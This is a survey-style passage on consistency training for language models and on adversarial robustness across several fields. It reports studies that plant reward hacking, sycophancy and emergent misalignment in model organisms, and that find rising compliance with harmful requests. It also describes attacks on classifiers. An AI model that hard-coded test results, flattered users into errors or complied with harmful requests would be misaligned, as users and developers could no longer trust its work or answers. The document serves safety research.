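BCT, ACT and OPCT assume that the clean prompt deserves more trust than the wrapped one. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) instead bases that trust on how easily a program can check the answer. A program can mark a multiple-choice answer exactly, but an open-ended answer usually needs a judge model, which makes mistakes that the model in training can learn to exploit.

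Penalising any difference between the two formats can make a model worse. If a model handles 90% of cases correctly as multiple-choice questions and 50% as open-ended requests, training could close the gap by raising the second figure to 90% or by lowering the first to 50%. The paper's method, Anchor Invariance Regularization, holds the result on the checkable multiple-choice version fixed and pulls only the open-ended version towards it, much as ACT freezes the clean activations.

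The method adds this penalty to reinforcement learning that compares groups of answers, with each group covering several versions of the same problem. Across safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, the paper reports that group accuracy rose by 12.71% on familiar kinds of problem and consistency by 33.49% on unfamiliar ones. Both figures measure how well correct behaviour carries over between versions of a problem, not how often attacks succeed, so they don't show how the trained models would do against an attacker who adapts to them.

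## 2026: consistency training on models with known faults

A consistency loss for language models, like the agreement term in TRADES, rewards agreement whether or not the answers are right. If a model gives bad advice on most prompts and good advice on a few, training for agreement could spread the bad advice to the rest. Irpan and colleagues warned that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, so they filtered their jailbreak prompts.

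Africa and Mani (2026) tested this objection at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. Their consistency non-neutrality hypothesis is that training for agreement generally changes how often a model misbehaves, and that whether the rate rises or falls depends on the fault. They expected this training to weaken brittle faults, which come and go as the prompt or the sampling changes, and to strengthen stable ones. A method counts as non-neutral for a fault if it changes the fault rate by more than a chosen threshold, such as five percentage points.

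### Four planted faults

Natural faults are hard to study because nobody knows exactly what caused them. Africa and Mani therefore used "model organisms", models fine-tuned to have one known fault:

- Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The training examples included code that hard-codes the expected test results.
- Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows narrow training. The models trained on 3,000 examples of risky financial advice, then answered 56 open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.
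- Sycophancy came from only about 20 examples, in which a user states the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. In the test, the user's answer is wrong.
- A spurious correlation is a misleading shortcut. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mention "ambiance" are positive, and the test reverses the pattern.

Five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, trained five times for each fault, gave 100 faulty models. Two models with 70 billion parameters, trained once for each fault, gave another eight. The experiment then had three phases:

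1. Fine-tune a model until it has the fault. The average fault rate after this phase was 78% for sycophancy, 76% for reward hacking, 40% for the spurious correlation and 18% for emergent misalignment.
2. Let the faulty model answer new prompts, and use a consistency method to turn its answers into training labels.
3. Fine-tune the faulty model on those labels and measure the fault rate again.

Five of the seven methods follow this procedure, but only two choose among several answers. Self-confidence samples three answers to a prompt and keeps the one the model gives the highest average probability. Diverse decoding produces three answers with different search procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one. Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in at least one other format. Self-refinement has the model improve its own draft, and self-rewarding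 adds the model's own score to a single answer.

Of the seven methods, only BCT and ACT defend against wrapped prompts. Both skip the labelling phase and train the faulty model directly on pairs of clean and wrapped prompts. The other five do not train a model to ignore misleading text.

### When the highest-scoring answer is the worse one

Africa and Mani proved a result about methods that draw k independent answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. If η never falls as s rises, selection cannot lower the fault rate, and a larger k can only raise it or leave it unchanged. If η never rises as s rises, selection cannot raise the fault rate.

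For example, suppose that half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers and 20% of the low-scoring ones are faulty. A single random answer is faulty 40% of the time. The better-scoring of two answers is a high-scoring one with probability 3/4, so its fault rate is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

With four answers, the rate is 57.5%. If the high-scoring answers instead have the 20% fault rate, choosing between two answers lowers the rate from 40% to 30%. If both groups have the same fault rate, selection doesn't change it.

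The result covers only the answers used as labels, so a model trained on them can still behave differently on other prompts. The result also assumes that all the answers come from the same distribution, which is not true with diverse decoding.

The scores were only weakly related to the faults. In one typical measurement, the fault rate ranged only from 47% to 56% across ten score bands. If the rate changed steadily across the bands, choosing the best-scoring of three answers would change it by only two or three percentage points.

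### Changes by fault and method

The table gives the average change in the fault rate, in percentage points, for the five smaller models. The control fine-tunes the faulty model on one ordinary answer per prompt, with no scoring, filtering or rewriting. The control covers four of the five models.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
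| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| Control | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment mostly fell, while sycophancy mostly rose. The spurious correlation changed little under the five labelling methods, but BCT and ACT changed it in opposite directions. Individual runs varied widely, so Africa and Mani relied mainly on the share of runs in which the fault rate fell. Across all seven methods and both size groups, the rate fell in 72% of runs for emergent misalignment, 63% for reward hacking, 50% for the spurious correlation and 25% for sycophancy.

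BCT and ACT account for much of the apparent success against reward hacking. They reduced it in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 72 of 135 (53%) for the other five methods.

The large falls under BCT and ACT may partly reflect damage to the models. Average accuracy on MMLU, the four-option exam, was 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with about 52% after the other methods. A model that can no longer write working code may also be unable to exploit a coding test. The size of the damage is uncertain because the paper's tables conflict. The 482 runs with the five labelling methods average about 52% on MMLU when grouped by method, but the same number of runs average about 33% when grouped by model.

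Almost all of the rise in sycophancy under the labelling methods comes from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which had no chat training before the experiment. Its sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points. The average over all five models was about 4 points, so the other four averaged close to zero. In the chat-trained version of the same model, sycophancy fell by 0.2 points. The share of runs in which sycophancy fell makes the methods look more harmful than these averages do, because it groups runs with no change with runs in which sycophancy rose.

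At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, although it had usually fallen in the smaller models. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models carry out reward hacking more coherently, which would make it a stable fault. The ten runs apply five methods to only two faulty models, so they are weak evidence about the effect of model size.

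### Training on unselected answers

The control measures how much of the change comes from training a model on its own answers. It lowered reward hacking by 7.1 points, compared with an average of 9.1 for the five labelling methods. Diverse decoding did much better than the control, but self-confidence, multi-view consistency and self-rewarding did no better. The control lowered the rate of emergent misalignment by an average of 0.8 points, and the labelling methods lowered it by an average of 1.7.

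Another test varied the number of candidate answers from 1 to 16 on Llama-3.1-8B with planted reward hacking. Self-rewarding reduced reward hacking most, by 22.0%, with one candidate, when there is nothing to select, and did not reduce it with eight. Diverse decoding reduced it by 14.6% with one candidate but increased it by 9.8% with two. The selection result predicts that reward hacking changes steadily in one direction as the number of candidates grows, so selection probably explains little of the effect.

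Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in the kind of text the model trains on. A third test supports this, though its figures are hard to interpret. When they replaced half of the labels with ones from another 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the reduction in reward hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. With labels from a 70-billion-parameter model, the reduction shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. But the stated starting rate was only 22.8%, which cannot fall by 39 percentage points, so either that rate or the unit must be wrong.

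Africa and Mani attribute the increase in sycophancy to selection, because the control did not increase it and most of the consistency methods did. The table fits that explanation poorly. Diverse decoding selects among answers but slightly lowered sycophancy. Of the five labelling methods, self-refinement and self-rewarding raised it most, though neither chooses among candidates. When Africa and Mani compared the labelling methods with the control on matching runs, only multi-view consistency was significantly worse, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

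One variant used a separate reward model to choose among the faulty model's answers, which is closer to commercial practice because developers often select training data this way. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, but the average rise was just 1.5 points.

The evidence that sycophancy is the more stable fault is also indirect. Africa and Mani compared the labels that an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model produced for the same prompts, and found that the labels diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while the reward hacks varied greatly. This comparison measures how much two models differ, but the hypothesis is about how much one model's behaviour changes when its prompt changes.

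### Why sycophancy fell in other studies

The rises of 10.0 points with BCT and 18.8 points with ACT contrast with the earlier results. Irpan and colleagues found that either method cut the rate at which Gemma 3 27B chose the user's wrong answer from 32% to about 20%. Han and colleagues reported an average fall from 15.4% to 8.1% with OPCT and to 11.2% with BCT.

The most obvious difference is in the starting models. The earlier studies used models with no planted fault, and clean prompts rarely contained anything to trigger sycophancy in them. Africa and Mani began consistency training with models that were sycophantic 78% of the time, and they argue that these models' answers to clean prompts often already contained the fault.

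That explanation does not fit their example of a prompt pair. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the wrapped one asks whether the user is right that it is 14. The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so its answer cannot be sycophantic in the same way. The prompts also ask for different things, a calculation and a check, whereas in the earlier studies the wrapped prompt asked the same question as the clean one and only added a remark. ACT also has little to match here, because the two prompts share little more than their closing markers.

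The training method may differ too. The paper's main text describes BCT in the usual way, but its appendix gives a formula that compares the model's predictions at the shared end of the two prompts, which would not train the response. The judge also had to label each answer as either agreement or correction, so it could have counted a damaged model as sycophantic when it failed to correct the user.

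Filtering is a less likely explanation. Han and colleagues kept pairs in which the model answered the clean question wrongly. They used all 14,222 pairs for two models and dropped only responses with a broken format for the third. In one training example, the user says they are confident in D, a wrong answer, and the model also picks D when that remark is removed. Copying the clean answer then teaches the model to agree with the user's mistake. Sycophancy still fell overall, presumably because such examples were a minority. Han and colleagues list OPCT's reliance on good clean answers as a limitation, but neither study tested it on models with planted faults.

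A model with a planted fault can still answer clean prompts well. Inoculation prompting, for example, adds an instruction to misbehave while a model trains on bad examples, so that the model behaves well without the instruction. The fault can return when a prompt contains a similar instruction. *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training* proposes using the model's good answers to prompts without the instruction as training targets for prompts with it. Gautam and colleagues' BCT results on faults tied to a system prompt suggest that this can work.

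### Fault rates and attack success

The study measures how often models misbehave on fixed test prompts, and no attacker searched for prompts that would defeat the trained models. The lower rates of reward hacking and emergent misalignment are therefore evidence about alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), not evidence of robustness. The sycophancy test comes closer to measuring robustness because a misleading claim in the prompt causes the error, but it covers only one kind of arithmetic problem.

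Africa and Mani also ran StrongREJECT, a test that scores a model's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 after it, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The main text correctly describes this as more compliance with harmful requests, but one passage in the appendix takes higher scores to mean safer models and calls the change restored safety. The score also depends on how useful an answer is, so part of the rise could come from models getting better at writing answers.

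Africa and Mani recommend removing stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and attacking the model again afterwards. The near-zero change in the chat-trained Llama model supports the first recommendation, though only for one model and one narrow form of sycophancy.

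## Whether robustness carries over to other attacks, data and fields

A robust accuracy figure describes one trained model under one kind of attack on one set of test inputs. In use, an attacker may choose a kind of change the model never trained on, and the inputs may come from other cameras, places or people. Robustness can carry over unevenly in language models. Training one model against jailbreaks made it less sycophantic, but training it to stay calm made it easier to jailbreak.

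Researchers have also rebuilt these defences for faces, radar images and network traffic. Developers train or adapt a different model for each field, so good results there show that a method can be reused, but not that a trained model's robustness transfers.

### Why robustness to one norm can fail under another

A linear score is enough to show the conflict between norms. If the attacker's budget is ε, the largest possible shift in the score is

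- ε times the sum of the absolute weights under the l-infinity norm;
- ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights under the l2 norm;
- ε times the largest absolute weight under the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels.

Suppose one classifier puts a weight of 1 on a single pixel, another puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 pixels, and both classify an image correctly by a margin of 0.2. An l2 attacker can shift both scores equally far. An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.03 can shift the single-pixel score by only 0.03, but can shift the 100-pixel score by 0.3 and flip its decision. An l1 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can shift the single-pixel score by 0.5, which flips its decision, but can shift the 100-pixel score by only 0.05. Training against l-infinity attacks therefore favours a few large weights, while training against l1 attacks favours many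 small ones. The example is only a rough guide to deep networks.

Some harmless-looking changes are large under every norm. If an attacker moves the edge between a dark area (0.2) and a bright one (0.8) by one pixel, each pixel along the edge changes by 0.6. That is 19 times the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255, so training within that budget never includes such a change.

### 180 attacks on 16 models

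Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack:

- changes limited by the l1, l2 or l-infinity norm;
- shifts in colour;
- two spatial attacks, StAdv and elastic, which move pixels instead of recolouring them;
- two attacks on the values that JPEG compression stores;
- changes limited by LPIPS, a distance that matches human perception more closely than the norms do.

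Kang and colleagues designed the elastic and JPEG attacks in 2019 to test models on attacks they had not trained for. Dai and colleagues ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks. The top models in their rankings had trained on at most 11.6% of these.

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so raw accuracies are difficult to compare. The benchmark instead gives each model a competitiveness ratio for each attack:

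CR = 100 × (the model's accuracy) / (accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on exactly that attack)

A model with 30% accuracy where the specialist has 60% scores 50. One ranking uses a model's average score over the attacks and the other uses its lowest.

A network trained on l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks with extra training images had the best average, 67.76. Without the extra images, the same method scored 63.54, and its clean accuracy fell from 88.87% to 81.45%. A network trained only on l2 attacks, but with a million additional synthetic images, came second with 65.44. More data thus helped about as much as training on a wider range of attacks, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

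The best worst-case score was 3.30. The specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so this model labelled at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. The ratio is a demanding standard because each specialist has to resist only one attack and no single network may be able to match them all, but accuracy below guessing is a failure even without that comparison. Talluri also found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness across several norms on RobustBench models.

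Spatial attacks were the most effective. The best score on elastic attacks was 38.48, from a model trained against l-infinity changes, and the best on StAdv was 50.35, from a model trained against LPIPS changes.

Raising the average score did not reliably raise the worst one. Dai and colleagues trained networks against LPIPS changes in separate experiments. Training for longer raised the average score but lowered the worst one, because the networks became weaker against elastic attacks. A million synthetic images raised the average to 69.14 and left the worst score about the same. Dai and colleagues call 69.14 a new record, but it is not comparable with the leaderboard scores because these experiments used weaker norm-based attacks. Larger networks also did worse than small ones, perhaps because they fit the training attack too closely.

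A model's accuracy can also change abruptly between attacks of similar difficulty. The benchmark measures this with a stability constant. It compares an attack from training with another that specialists find almost equally hard, and divides the difference in the model's accuracy by the difference in difficulty. The constant is the largest such ratio. The model with the best average had a constant of 1,901, which is about what a 19-point difference in accuracy would produce if the attacks differed in difficulty by 0.01 points. However, a single pair of attacks with nearly identical difficulty can inflate the constant.

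The benchmark excludes defences that make random choices, lack usable gradients or run an optimisation for each input. Its results therefore apply to trained classifiers and do not show how well randomised smoothing or most purifiers would perform.

### Attacks that appear after training

An attack type that was absent from training may still have something in common with the ones that were present. Face recognition provides an example. A face-recognition system compares the features of two photographs and accepts them as the same person if they are similar enough. An attacker can lower the similarity by making the face look slightly older or by turning the head. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, built such an attack, called BoundStyle:

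1. Find a latent code from which an image generator reproduces the photograph.
2. Compute how the similarity to the person's stored photograph changes with the code.
3. Move the code to lower the similarity, but keep it within an l2 distance β of its starting point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, up to 30 times in the tests.

StyleAT, the defence from Shapira and colleagues, fine-tunes the recognition network on ordinary photographs, photographs altered with a quick three-step version of BoundStyle, and those same altered photographs with PGD pixel changes added. They also tested it against DiffPrivate, an attack not used in training, which edits faces with a diffusion model. On pairs from LFW, a standard collection of face photographs, the RepVGG network recognised 50.0% of the altered faces at the largest budget after the training, compared with 38.0% before.

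However, DiffPrivate overlaps with what StyleAT trains on. Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPrivate adds invisible pixel changes as well as visible edits, and StyleAT's training also includes pixel changes. Pixel training raised accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 percentage points but changed accuracy against BoundStyle by only about one point. Part of the gain against DiffPrivate, the unseen attack, therefore probably came from training on pixel changes.

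A defence can raise accuracy under one attack and lower it under another. Training on faces with adversarial patches raised a ResNet's accuracy under a medium-strength DiffPrivate attack from 71.8% to 85.6%, but lowered it under the strongest BoundStyle attack from 39.5% to 35.4%. When the attacker ignored the defence, DiffPure similarly improved accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 36.6 points but reduced it against BoundStyle by up to 6.0 points.

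Another approach is to keep training the model as new attacks appear. Talluri describes 2025 work by Dai and colleagues that did this, adding a penalty on the logits to preserve the model's resistance to earlier attacks. The method does not guarantee resistance to attacks the model has not been trained on.

### Data from another distribution

AugMix and similar methods raise accuracy on foggy or noisy images that haven't been attacked. Measuring adversarial robustness on unfamiliar data is harder, because evaluators also have to attack the images.

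CLIP, the encoder trained on captioned images, suits such a test because it can classify a new dataset without further training. It compares each image with a short text description of every class and picks the closest. In *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) applied each of three existing adversarial fine-tuning methods to CLIP using TinyImageNet, then tested the resulting models on 16 other datasets. The attack was ten-step PGD with a budget of 1/255. The table shows some of the results for PMG-AFT, the method with the highest average robust accuracy.

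| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| STL10 (ten common objects) | 88.56% | 73.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.69% | 40.66% |
| ImageNet | 36.12% | 21.43% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 36.61% | 18.57% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 18.53% | 12.60% |
| Country211 (where a photograph was taken) | 4.64% | 2.12% |
| Average of all 16 | 42.30% | 28.76% |

Robust accuracy ranged from 2% to 73% across datasets, so the result on one dataset is a poor guide to the result on another. Clean accuracy on the new dataset is a much better guide, as its correlation with robust accuracy over the 16 datasets is 0.96. Much of that correlation reflects how difficult each dataset is, since telling 211 countries apart is harder than telling ten objects apart. Robust accuracy can also be misleading when the model cannot do the task at all. On PCAM, where the task is to detect whether a tissue sample contains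 a tumour, PMG-AFT had 46.18% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 50.03%, no better than chance.

The ranking of methods carried over better than the level of robustness. On average, PMG-AFT beat TeCoA and TeCoA beat FARE. Across all pairs of methods and all datasets, 44 of the 48 comparisons agreed with that order. Three methods are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests a developer can choose a method using familiar data and should then measure its robustness again on the data the model will receive.

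Part of the loss in clean accuracy came from the narrow training data. The original CLIP averaged 61.51% clean accuracy on the 16 datasets. Fine-tuning on TinyImageNet without attacks lowered this to 55.80%, while PMG-AFT lowered it to 42.30%.

StyleAT's gains also depended on the dataset. Under the strongest BoundStyle attack, it raised the ResNet's accuracy from 39.5% to 50.7% on LFW but only from 34.6% to 35.3% on VGG-Face, another collection of faces. The VGG-Face gain amounts to one more correct pair of photographs out of 156. At a smaller attack budget (β = 2), the gains were 13.5 points on LFW and 5.8 on VGG-Face. Neither collection was in the training data, so familiarity with LFW does not explain the difference.

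### Votes over generated views

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from the echoes of its own signal, and the same vehicle looks very different from different angles. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation to defend a classifier. A generative model takes the suspect image and the angles from which the radar recorded it, and produces ten images of the vehicle from randomly chosen angles. The classifier labels all ten, and the majority vote gives the final label. The method resembles randomised smoothing, with new views in place of noise, but the robustness certificate from randomised smoothing does not apply because its proof depends on the known distribution of the noise.

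On images of ten types of ground vehicle, the strongest PGD attack reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0.00%, while the defended system's accuracy was 94.18%. Brignac and colleagues also tried attacks that imitate physical changes to the target. With three artificial reflecting points on the vehicle, accuracy was 30.51% without the defence and 85.63% with it.

However, Brignac and colleagues made all these attacks on the classifier alone, so the attacks did not take the generative model into account. They leave attacks on the whole system to future work. Early input transformations also looked strong in tests of this kind, but accuracy fell to 0% when Athalye and colleagues attacked the whole system.

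The reported rise in clean accuracy, from 90.00% to 94.72%, is also doubtful evidence that generated views help. A vote over copies with very faint random noise reached 99.45% on the same clean images. The percentages also do not fit the stated test set of 500 images, since 94.72% of 500 is 473.6, which is not a whole number.

### Agreement between views for vision-language models

Besides comparing fine-tuned models, Liu and colleagues proposed a defence that leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and corrects each image as it arrives:

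1. Make a small change to the image that moves its features away from their current position. This "counterattack" comes from an earlier defence, TTC.
2. Average CLIP's predictions over several flipped or slightly noisy views, and use the result as a provisional answer.
3. Search for a correction of at most 4/255 per pixel value that brings the image's features closer to the provisional answer and further from the strongest rival class.
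4. Average the logits for two views of the corrected image.

Robust accuracy averaged 51.68% across the 16 datasets, compared with 2.70% for the original CLIP and 39.17% for TTC. Most of the improvement over TTC came from averaging views, which alone gave 48.01%. Clean accuracy fell from 61.51% to 60.21%.

Liu and colleagues describe their attacks as adaptive, but the attacker knew only CLIP's weights and had no access to the correction step. The comparison with PMG-AFT's 28.76% is unfair because the attack on PMG-AFT, which has no hidden step, targeted the complete system.

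The same defence also improved robustness on medical images, under the same limitation. BioMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medicine, averaged 0.08% robust accuracy on six datasets without the defence and 34.00% with it. Robust accuracy with the defence ranged from 16.56% on images of colon tissue to 57.58% on chest X-rays.

### Ensembles for network intrusion detection

Intrusion detectors classify network traffic as normal or malicious from summary features of each connection. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) trained fifteen detectors, used eight attack methods to make adversarial examples on one of them, and tested the examples on the rest. She also built ensembles from nine of the detectors that did best on clean data.

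The ensembles averaged 0.87 balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the shares of normal and malicious traffic that a detector labels correctly. Two single models scored higher, with 0.91 for LGBM, a decision-tree method, and 0.89 for a small neural network. This may be because the ensemble members were chosen for their accuracy on clean data. Several of the tree-based detectors that did best on clean data lost much of their accuracy under attack, and a majority vote is wrong when enough members fail on the same input.

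Balanced accuracy also hides how often the attacks worked, because the malicious traffic in the test included many unaltered examples. Between 52% and 60% of the altered examples got past the ensembles, about the same as the 56% average for single detectors. (The paper's abstract gives 41%, but its detection rates fit 56%.)

Alatawi's ensemble, trained on adversarial examples, reduced the attack success rate to 3%. But the same eight methods produced both the training and test examples, and the ensemble had learned to label adversarial examples as a separate "adversarial" class. Another of Alatawi's classifiers identified with 97% accuracy which method had produced an example, so each method leaves recognisable traces. The ensemble may have learned those traces, and a different attack tool might not leave them.

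### Results across fields

The table compares the main results. The figure before each arrow comes from the undefended model, except with the plain intrusion-detection ensembles, where it comes from the best single detector.

| Field and study | Method | Attack | Adaptive? | Result under attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, Brignac and colleagues | Vote over ten generated views | PGD | No | 0.00% → 94.18% | 90.00% → 94.72% |
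| Faces (LFW, RepVGG), Shapira and colleagues | Training on altered faces | BoundStyle, β = 3 | Yes | 40.5% → 54.3% | 99.1% → 99.5% |
| Faces (VGG-Face, ResNet), Shapira and colleagues | Training on altered faces | BoundStyle, β = 3 | Yes | 34.6% → 35.3% | 100% → 100% |
| 16 image datasets, Liu and colleagues | Correction and agreement between views | PGD, 1/255 | No | 2.70% → 51.68% | 61.51% → 60.21% |
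| Six medical datasets, Liu and colleagues | Correction and agreement between views | Budget of 1/255 | No | 0.08% → 34.00% | 44.90% → 44.63% |
| Network intrusion, Alatawi | Plain ensembles | Eight transferred attacks | No | Balanced accuracy 0.91 → 0.87 | – |
| Network intrusion, Alatawi | Ensemble trained on attacks | The same eight attacks | No | Attack success 56% → 3% | – |

The largest gains come from the tests in which the attacker ignored the defence. In the face study, Shapira and colleagues measured both cases with the strongest DiffPrivate attacks. The defended RepVGG recognised 88.9% of the LFW faces when they made the attacks on the undefended version, but only 50.0% when they made them on the defended version itself.

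### Meaning, constraints and repeated attempts

Checking that an alteration leaves the correct answer unchanged is harder outside ordinary photographs. Limiting changes to a generator's latent code does not guarantee that a face still looks like the same person. At the largest budgets in the face study, which Shapira and colleagues treat as stress tests, people became much worse at matching the altered photographs, so some of the network's "errors" may be reasonable answers. For network traffic, nobody can tell from a list of altered features whether the connection would still do harm.

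The altered input also has to be possible. Alatawi's attacks changed the summary features of a connection directly, without producing real packets. In real traffic, these features depend on one another. Ten ordinary TCP packets, for example, need at least 400 bytes for their headers alone. Some of the successful attacks may therefore be impossible on a real network, which would make the detectors look weaker than they are. The absence of an adaptive attacker makes them look stronger, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

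Radio signals raise the same difficulty. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Jamming Identification with Differential Transformer for Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, classify the signals that jam drone communications. Their network takes as input a picture of each signal's strength over time and frequency. They defend it by combining several randomly masked views and training for consistent outputs. In their threat model, the attacker adds a change directly to the network's input. A real attacker would have to transmit a signal that produces the altered picture after travelling through the air, and many altered pictures do not correspond to any signal.

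Such constraints can help the defender because they remove options that an attacker on images would have. They also make robustness harder to test. Without the constraints, an attack may find only impossible inputs, but enforcing them makes the search harder and may cause the attack to miss adversarial inputs that exist.

The number of attempts an attacker gets also matters. A face-recognition system can lock an account after a few failures, but a network intruder can often keep sending altered traffic. Alatawi's adversarially trained ensemble let through 3% of attacks on average. It stopped seven of the eight attack methods completely, but the eighth, ZOO, succeeded 27% of the time. An attacker who used only ZOO would have a 96% chance of getting through at least once in ten independent attempts.
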